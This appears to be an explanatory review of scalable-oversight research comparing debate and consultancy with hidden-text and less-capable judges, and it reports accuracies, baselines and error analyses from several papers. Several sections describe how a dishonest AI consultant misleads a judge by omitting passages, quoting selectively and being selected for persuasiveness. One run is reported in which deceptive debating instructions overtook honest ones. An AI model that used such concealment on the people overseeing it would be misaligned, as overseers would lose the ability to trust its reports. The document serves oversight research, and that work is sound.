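# Hidden information or lesser skill: what makes the judge weak in AI oversight experiments

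## How an oversight experiment makes its judge weak

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so their ratings would tend to reward code that merely looks right.

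Researchers want to know in advance which methods of supervision could cope with that situation. They cannot test it directly, because if no person can recognise the right answer, no person can grade the test. So they build small versions of the problem. An experimenter takes questions with known answers and hides the answers from a *judge*, the person or model that must decide which answer is correct. The judge hears from AI systems (or people playing their part) that are better at the task and may be arguing for something false. The experimenter then checks the judge's decisions against the known answers.

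An oversight experiment is informative only if the judge is weak in some respect, since a judge who already knows the answer needs no help. Experimenters have mostly made the judge weak in one of two ways. Some let the other side read a text that the judge can't see. Others choose a less able judge and show it everything.

### Sandwiching

Much of this work follows a design that Ajeya Cotra named "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model's ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people, and the experimenter looks for a procedure that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would if expert software engineers had trained it.

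Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They dropped the experts and used multiple-choice questions whose answers were already known. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they worked on one of two tasks. The first was a set of specialised exam questions, many on subjects the participants had never studied. The second was a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read instead of the 15 to 30 it would ordinarily take.

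On each task, one of the five participants turned out not to be weak. Working alone, the stronger participant scored 84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results because someone who beats the model unaided probably already has whatever the model could supply. Each time experimenters pick a judge, they have to check whether that person can beat the model unaided.

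### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who then decides. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the best way to win is to tell the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a version with language models. In each of three rounds, the two debaters write their arguments simultaneously, having read each other's arguments from any earlier rounds. Each debater has a private scratchpad for reasoning, and the judge reads only the arguments.

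Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced *consultancy* as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, for two reasons. First, consultancy resembles RLHF, in which one person also judges one unreliable expert. If raters cannot tell true from false, training will favour whatever sounds true, and telling a consultant to defend a falsehood deliberately creates a worst case of that process. Second, an even split makes the comparison with debate fair. A judge who faces two debaters knows that one of them is wrong and starts from even odds, and the judge of a consultancy starts from even odds only if the consultant is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length limits, so that the judge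 could get as much argument per round from one adviser as from two debaters.

Consultancy resembles the way people already use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge. But an ordinary chatbot does not set out to defend the wrong answer half the time, and several researchers think that comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a win for debate over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

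The usual remedy is *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it as the cleaner comparison because the adviser never has to defend an answer it would reject. But the result depends heavily on how often the adviser is right to begin with. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol in which the model picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Given a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore look very accurate without providing any oversight, and would also believe a later system that had learned to mislead. A method that beats assigned consultancy may well lose to open consultancy, so it matters which one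 an experiment used.

### A hidden text or a less able judge

In an appendix of advice to other researchers, Khan and colleagues sort debate experiments into information asymmetric, capability asymmetric and symmetric regimes, and suggest a different comparison for each.

| Regime | Difference between judge and debaters | Example | Suggested comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gap | The debaters can see material bearing on the question that the judge cannot | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with the text kept from the judge | Consultancy |
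| Capability gap | Both see the same material, but the judge is worse at reasoning about it | GPT-4-Turbo debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | The judge's own accuracy, given sample questions or step-by-step reasoning |
| No gap | None | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with nothing hidden | The same model's own accuracy, given the same aids |

An experiment can create an information gap by asking the judge about a science-fiction story it has not read, such as whether the captain turned the ship around because fuel was low or because of a warning from home. General knowledge doesn't help, because the author made the story up. The debaters have the whole text and may quote from it, and software marks the quotations that match it word for word. The judge can trust that such a *verified quote* is in the story, but not that the debater has chosen it fairly. Khan and colleagues point out that without this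 tool, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right.

The judge in this example may be just as intelligent as the debaters. The information gap also narrows as the debate goes on, because the judge sees more of the story with each quotation. Michael and colleagues penalized their judges slightly for each extra round, since debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually have revealed the whole story.

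A word problem can illustrate a capability gap. A jacket costs $50. The shop raises the price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. Does the jacket now cost $50 or $48? The judge sees every word the debaters see and may still choose $50. One debater can point out that the cut applies to $60, so it comes to $12, and the judge can check that step without any software. The judge can also ignore both debaters and work out the answer alone, which is called *re-solving*.

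Khan and colleagues recommended hidden texts partly because a judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters. Hiding the text also let them use their strongest model as the judge, the role in which they thought skill at weighing arguments mattered most. An experiment that relies on a capability gap cannot use its strongest model as the judge, and the gap takes more work to establish than a hidden text does. Elasky and colleagues measured how many problems each model could solve alone, and used only pairs in which the debater did better than the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing the unaided judge's accuracy with that of the stronger models advising it.

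*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes how early theoretical work on debate assumed a capability gap, in which the AI could solve the hardest problems in the class called PSPACE and the human could solve only problems in the class P. A problem is in P if the number of steps a computer needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE sets that limit on memory instead, so the computation may take far longer. The human and the AI see the same problem, but only the AI can solve it. The paper argues that even a superhuman system probably could not solve the worst cases of problems this hard, and that the theory should concern learning instead. Experiments with hidden texts replace this difference in ability with a difference in access to information. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe them as using an information gap to simulate a capability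 gap.

Some experiments fall between these types. In a *knowledge gap*, the debaters remember facts that the judge does not know, and there is no shared document to quote. The exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used partly create this kind of gap. Khan and colleagues warn that facts a model has memorized are hard to cite and hard for any tool to verify, so the judge cannot rely on verified quotes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a different gap by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

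### Baselines and the gap recovered

Suppose a judge is right 74% of the time after reading debates. Whether that is good depends on how the judge would have done otherwise. The *direct-answer baseline* is the judge's accuracy with the question, the answer options and no help. The *full-access baseline* is the judge's accuracy when the experimenter hands over the hidden text. *Performance gap recovered* places a method between a lower and an upper baseline:

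performance gap recovered = (method − direct answer) ÷ (upper baseline − direct answer)

If the judge of the spaceship story scores 50% unaided, 74% after a debate and 90% after reading the story, debate has closed 24 points of the 40-point gap, or 0.6 of it. This fraction is 0 if the method did not help, 1 if it helped as much as reading the story, and negative if the judge would have done better without it.

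Burns and colleagues devised the measure for a somewhat different purpose. They trained a strong model on labels from a weak one and measured how far it got towards the performance of the same strong model trained on true labels. Khan and colleagues applied the formula to debate, using the accuracy of a judge who has read the text as the upper end. That choice is hard to fault, because the judge and the questions stay the same and only the text is added.

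When nothing is hidden, the judge already has full access, so the direct-answer and full-access baselines are the same number and the formula divides by zero. The upper baseline then has to come from somewhere other than the judge. One option is the accuracy of the stronger models by themselves, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a copy of the stronger model with rewards from a program that checks its final answers against the true ones, and used that copy's accuracy as the upper baseline. Their lower baseline was the accuracy of a copy trained on the approval of a judge who heard no opposing side. With these baselines, the same formula measures how good the trained model became, whereas Khan and colleagues used it to measure how often the judge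 was right.

These choices can change the score a great deal. Suppose a judge gets 70% of word problems right alone and 76% after a debate. That six-point gain recovers 0.4 of the gap to a stronger model that scores 85% on the same problems, but only 0.2 of the gap to a perfect score. Scores from experiments with and without a hidden text should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

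The baseline is also a problem, mainly when a text is hidden from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. A judge who answers directly has seen none of the story, while a judge who reads a debate has seen quotations from it, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more of the text. Elasky and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding evidence for a judge and helping the judge verify an answer the judge can already see.

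Any result from these experiments therefore leaves open how much of the measured benefit comes from the method and how much from the way the experimenter made the judge weak. It also leaves open which kind of weakness the overseers of superhuman systems will have. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judge only in what they could read, and that later models may instead be better at reasoning or some other skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues expect the difference to extend to mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and want experiments to reflect that. The answer is not obvious in the case of the million lines of code. The overseer can open every file, so nothing is hidden in the way the story was, but may have time to read only a small part of the code and may not understand that part.

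## People debating a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues made their judges weak by not letting them read the short story being debated. People played every role in the main experiment. The researchers wanted to see how debate works when the debaters are skilled, and in 2023 the best debaters were still human, so they hired members of New York University's debate team to stand in for future AI systems.

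### The stories and the questions

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted reading questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read texts of up to 6,000 words and write questions with four possible answers. One group of readers answered with no time limit. Another group had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and about half of the 6,737 questions were hard. When three new readers answered the hard questions with no time limit, their majority vote was still right on 89.1% of them.

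Michael and colleagues used only hard questions about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. They kept questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle a debate. They also cut each question's four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers most often rated the best decoy. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so the direct-answer baseline was about 50%.

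### The rules and the score

The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

A debate began with the judge reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. The two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. The judge then commented or asked questions and each debater replied in turn, until the judge chose to stop. The judge saw the two speeches only once both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. Two debaters could therefore quote at most 500 characters in a round, or 1.8% of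 an average story.

The judge's score rewarded accuracy and charged for time:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Suppose a judge continues twice and stops with 80% on one answer. If that answer is correct, the score is log₂(0.8) − 0.10, or −0.42. If it is wrong, the correct answer had 20%, and the score is log₂(0.2) − 0.10, or −2.42.

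The logarithmic score penalizes judges for overstating their confidence. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who is 80% sure has an expected score of −0.72 if they report 80% and −1.34 if they report 99%. The deduction was small enough that a judge at 90% would gain from another round that raised their confidence to 92%. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, and ranked them on a leaderboard to make them care about the result.

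Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. There was no penalty for length, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Consultancy followed the same rules, except that its length limits were doubled.

### Debate against consultancy

Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. Michael and colleagues also ran both methods with GPT-4 as debater and consultant, keeping human judges, and found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy.

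| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Some of the questions were flawed, so Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the official answers to estimate that even a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Human debate recovered 80% of the gap between a 50% baseline and that ceiling, and human consultancy recovered 56%.

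Human debates were also only 68% as long as human consultancies. Judges saw 3.5% of the story on average in debates, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, so debate's lead can't come from judges seeing more of the hidden text.

The judges' scores look worse than their accuracies. A judge who gave even odds and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. Judges of human consultancies were right three times in four, but they lost points for using more rounds and for being too confident when they were wrong.

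The statistical evidence for the ten-point difference is not very strong. The p-value was 0.04, or 0.0487 after Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges. They also started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise the consultancy baseline until June, and some of the participants had changed by then. The case for debate depends partly on the difference itself and partly on how well the researchers can explain it.

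### How a lone adviser hides a passage

A verified quote proves that a passage is in the story, but the judge can't use quotes to rule out the existence of other passages, and a dishonest consultant can exploit this.

Suppose one passage in the story shows that the consultant's answer is wrong. The consultant leaves it out and quotes others that seem to support the answer. The judge asks whether anything in the story supports the other answer, and the consultant says no. An honest consultant could truthfully give the same reply, so the judge learns very little from it, and can't search the story to check whether the consultant is hiding a passage.

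An opponent changes this, because the opponent has also read the story and wins by quoting the passage. If the opponent finds nothing to quote, the judge has some reason to believe that there was nothing to find. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters quoted less per round than consultants. The judge can give some weight to a claim that an opponent has failed to refute, while a consultant has to back up every claim with quotations.

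Michael and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the story "The Cool War", which they chose because debate succeeded on it and consultancy failed. A Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the judge had to decide whether he wanted to use them as scapegoats or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The first answer is correct. The honest debater quoted the lines in which Pashkov takes an invoice he has lifted from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% confident in the correct answer.

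The consultant had to defend the other answer and kept returning to Pashkov's remark to the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked what evidence an opponent would use. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans are later arrested, called this a "tough sell" and left out the planted invoice. The judge then asked for the story's opening and ending, but neither contained the invoice. After eleven rounds the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

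A determined judge can sometimes get around an omission. In another consultancy, about a story called "Muck Man", the question was whether the main benefit of having one's body altered for life on other planets was superhuman powers or a shorter prison sentence. The consultant argued for superhuman powers. Each verified quote was numbered by its position in the story, so the judge could see where the consultant had skipped text, and insisted on seeing it. In one of the missing passages, the judge read that hardly anyone wanted the alteration. The judge went from 65% confidence in the wrong answer to 90% in the correct one. This took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical. Filling the gaps would be much harder if the source were a library instead of a short story.

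Economists have studied the same problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what each party wants. Such a decision maker can treat a party's silence about one of those variables as an admission. A judge who hasn't read the story knows what the consultant wants but not what the story might contain, so can't tell which silences are suspicious.

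Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough to help a poorly informed decision maker. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a condition under which it is enough: some party must want the truth known, whatever it is. A debate between two opposite answers meets this condition because one debater always gains if the judge learns the truth, though that debater still has to find the right passage and use it.

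### What went wrong when judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. None of the failed debates had this label. Their most common problem, found in 46% of them, was that the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or just after switching sides, before anyone could reply.

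These percentages come from about 25 failures of each kind, so the 52% is roughly 13 consultancies. Still, they fit the explanation above. They also suggest that debate would work better with more skilful advisers, because honest debaters would miss less evidence, while consultancy would work worse, because dishonest consultants would hide it better. Michael and colleagues are cautious about the prediction for debate, because dishonest debaters would improve too, and there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

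GPT-4 fits the same pattern, because it was bad at hiding information. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). They learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or for its view of the other answer, and its replies often revealed that its own answer was wrong. In GPT-4's debate about "The Cool War", the debater with the wrong answer itself quoted a line about the invoice.

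GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About a third of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people. Michael and colleagues think that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a weak liar, and that better prompts might have drawn out more skill. An opponent adds little if the consultant already fails to hide information from the judge, so this result shows how GPT-4 argued in 2023 and is poor evidence about more capable systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, however, where people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, debate between AI advisers outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10%.

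The explanation also shows that debate's lead over consultancy depends heavily on the story being hidden. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) compares ordinary consultancy to a one-round debate with one side randomly removed. When the judge can't read the story, this removes the only person who could show the judge the missing passage. If the judge could read the story, a consultant might still argue misleadingly but could no longer hide the passage. Hiding the story therefore makes consultancy perform worse in a way that a capability gap alone would not.

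### Judges who could look at the story

Two earlier experiments used QuALITY questions without fully hiding the text, and neither found that debate helped. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for one answer to each question in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. The 194 judges, recruited online, could each see the entire story for 90 seconds and had another 30 seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations chosen for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the text.

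The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. On the questions with the most thoroughly vetted wrong answers, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Running out of time does not seem to have been the main problem, since most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up. About a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

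The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the next experiment had new writers rebut the original arguments (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). It used the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32. These judges could see the whole story for up to five minutes for each of two judgments, one before the rebuttals and one after. Michael and colleagues describe the judges in both experiments as having 90 seconds with the story, but that is true only of the first experiment.

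Judges did no better with the arguments than without them. After the rebuttals, those who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, and those who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. A second version of the task paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. These judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

Five minutes is not enough to read a 5,000-word story properly, so some of the information gap remained. But a judge with a search function can look for a missing passage and check whether a quotation is misleading in context. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges in the earlier work could learn so much by skimming that they had little reason to pay attention to the arguments. The accuracies are consistent with this, since judges with 90 seconds and no help already scored well above the 50% starting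 point of judges who could not see the story, leaving less room for a debate to improve accuracy.

Besides partial access, another possible explanation is that Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters and continue for as long as they liked, so a debater always had to expect another reply. But the number of rounds alone may matter less than this suggests. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one round and two, although the debaters were trained models rather than people.

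The experiments also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared giving judges arguments and quotations with giving them the quotations alone. The quotations came from writers on both sides, so the baseline already included much of what an opponent supplies when the story is hidden. Michael and colleagues never gave judges the quotations without the arguments. They showed that a second adviser helps when the judge cannot see the text, but not how much of the help comes from arguing and how much from finding the right passage.

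### How far the authors think the result extends

Michael and colleagues write that they tested only "a limited notion of expertise gap", in which the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. They say it is unclear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in skill at reasoning and persuasion. They still prefer a hidden text to a time limit because they think it is closer to judging a debate between systems that know far more than the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael calls the "blind judge" a proxy for a non-expert and cautions that the human experiment covered only one domain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a 2024 objection that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how fully such experiments can test what theory predicts for debate.

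One reason for caution is that the debaters could settle these questions by showing the judge 3.5% of a story, but some knowledge may be impossible to convey so briefly. Michael and colleagues give the examples of an expert's intuition and patterns learned from a great many cases, which even an honest debater might be unable to explain in a few sentences.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran a set of human debates, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could point confidently to the faulty step. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, and note that the physics debates had no quoted evidence and did not let the judge take part. Quotations let a debater supply a passage that the opponent left out, but they don't expose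 an error that the debater can't find.

The group wanted to move beyond hidden stories. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, co-author Bowman (2023) explained that they wanted to test debate where smart, careful and well-resourced judges would still need the debaters, so they turned to graduate-level science questions. People trained in other sciences found these difficult even with tens of minutes and a search engine.

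## Language models debating hidden stories

When GPT-4 debated hidden stories in experiments by Michael and colleagues, it argued too badly to show whether debate between language models could work. Khan and colleagues ran their human trials between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and a procedure for selecting its most persuasive arguments. Debate clearly beat consultancy in these trials, and the paper became the best-known evidence in favour of debate. Quanta Magazine counted it among the first empirical tests to show that debate between language models can work with a less informed model as judge. The models are now several generations old, so the results show only how debate performed with the models of that time.

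### Accuracy with and without help

The questions again came from QuALITY's hard set of questions about science-fiction stories, with the correct answer and the best decoy as the two options. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters in each debate and the single consultant in each consultancy, and both formats ran for three rounds. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, so a judge read at most 900 words of argument in either format. They tried several language models as judges. These models tended to favour an answer because of its position, so each one judged every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

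The researchers also hired 30 people as judges and, after a trial period, kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. They avoided selecting for accuracy, which would have meant using the answer key.

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full text of the story | 92.5% | Not measured |

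The model judge was 48% accurate unaided, 76% accurate with debate, and 92.5% accurate when it could read the story, so debate closed 63% of the gap between answering unaided and reading the story. Consultancy closed only 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues reported that debate closed 60% of the gap.

The human figures are harder to interpret because no human judge read the stories. Khan and colleagues cited Pang and colleagues' study, in which readers scored 89% on hard questions. They expected readers to score higher on the questions in their own experiment, because they had kept only those that every reader without a time limit answered correctly. If the upper baseline is 89%, debate recovered 0.97 of the gap for human judges and consultancy recovered 0.62. If it is 100%, the figures are 0.70 and 0.45. The 60% baseline also came from a separate batch of 24 questions,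 which may have been easier or harder to guess than the 47 in the main test.

Human judges could question the debaters in half of the comparison and read a finished transcript in the other half. Their accuracy in debates was the same either way. This is evidence against the idea that Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed because Michael's judges could ask questions. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and barely significant with live questioning (p = 0.048).

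Human judges also had a fair sense of when they were right. When the researchers kept only verdicts on finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The model judges were overconfident, so their stated confidence was less useful for deciding which verdicts to trust.

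The judge's own ability still mattered when the story was hidden. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, said in a forum discussion that debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear benefit for GPT-3.5. Both models, like GPT-4-Turbo, judged without having read the story, but they were worse than GPT-4-Turbo at using what the debaters told them.

A small replication also found that debate helps the judge. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection of persuasive arguments. The judge was right 40% of the time unaided, 82.5% after a debate and 85% with the full text. With so few questions, the standard error on the debate figure is about six points, so the replication supports a large benefit but cannot show whether selecting persuasive arguments adds to it.

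### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues also studied what happens as debaters improve. They measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge chose its answer, a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The researchers used several models and best-of-N sampling to get debaters of varying skill. The debater wrote N versions of an argument. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that could not see the story then read each version beside a stock reply in which the opponent insisted on being right. The version that made this copy most confident in the debater's answer went into the debate. In some cases another model also criticised the argument and the debater revised it, but this produced less persuasive debaters than best-of-N did.

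Twenty debaters then met in a tournament. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. From the results, Khan and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the debater's rating minus the opponent's. The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main human test, which used the best of 16 versions, was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with no selection, so the formula gives it a win rate of about 69% against that opponent.

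Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. Those with higher overall ratings argued both answers more persuasively, but the correct answer gave them a larger advantage. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

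With consultants the trend reversed, and the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models trained with human feedback already argue well for the truth and badly for falsehoods. Selection then has more room to improve the false arguments, and no opponent answers them.

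The judge's agreeableness is another part of the explanation. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that Khan and colleagues' judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a judge believes 90 of 100 consultants, and 50 of the 100 are defending the wrong answer, then at least 40 of the consultants it believes must be wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60%, whatever the consultants write.

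In Fleming's replication, the judge believed 39 of 40 consultants who had the right answer and 27 of 40 who had the wrong one, which is 65% accuracy (Fleming reports 57.5%, but the two groups' results do not average to that). Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised Khan and colleagues' debate accuracy by four points and slightly lowered their consultancy accuracy. This would fit a judge whose errors in consultancy came mostly from consistently believing consultants too readily, since voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Human judges scored 78% with consultants of the same kind, so the model's 54% is due in good part to GPT-4-Turbo's weakness as a judge.

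Fabien Roger drew a different lesson from the same data in *Open consultancy*. Consultants with the right answer were still more convincing than those with the wrong one, even after heavy selection. A consultant trained to convince the judge and free to choose its answer would therefore usually do best to choose the right one. Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating debate on QuALITY with a consultant trained this way. A commenter objected that a non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another occasion, one that it is irrational. In a debate, the same person would have to compare the two arguments.

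It is uncertain how far the favourable trend for debate extends. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found the trend again on QuALITY with the story hidden. They had a language model rewrite debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping the instructions that won the most debates. Ratings and judge accuracy correlated at 0.892 for a small model with 7 billion parameters. However, that run had only ten questions, and the comparison included a family of instructions kept deliberately inept, which would tend to strengthen the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than earlier work had suggested.

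The best-of-N procedure limits what these results show about real training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that the stock reply lets a debater improve against the judge without facing a real opponent's best answer. The consultancy results, where the consultant faced no opponent, show why this matters.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues used software to check quotations against the story, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but the model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

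To find out how much verified quotes mattered, they ran three versions of debate and consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The debaters or consultants could only quote in the first version, could only argue in the second, and could do both, as usual, in the third. For both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone.

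The judge did badly with arguments that had no quotations, as one would expect, since the side with the wrong answer could make things up. More surprisingly, adding arguments to quotations made the judge less accurate. This suggests that debate did not work mainly by helping the judge follow the debaters' reasoning, because removing the reasoning would then have lowered accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer, presumably by letting it explain away passages that would otherwise have counted against it. They kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find the mixture more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

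This fits what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges, who gained from quotations but not from arguments. Elasky and colleagues attribute some of the gains with hidden stories to retrieving evidence, because debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

The comparison does not show that the opponent is useless, though. Even in the quotations-only version, each debater had a reason to look for the passage most damaging to the other side. Khan and colleagues separated the quotations from the prose around them, but they did not isolate how competition affected the debaters' search for passages.

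### Why human judges made mistakes

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates. Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 mistakes, reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. A single mistake could have several causes.

| Cause | Share of failed consultancies | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer | 74% | – |
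| Judge believed a wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Side with the correct answer used evidence poorly | 13% | 67% |
| Correct debater did not respond properly to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 4% | 2% |

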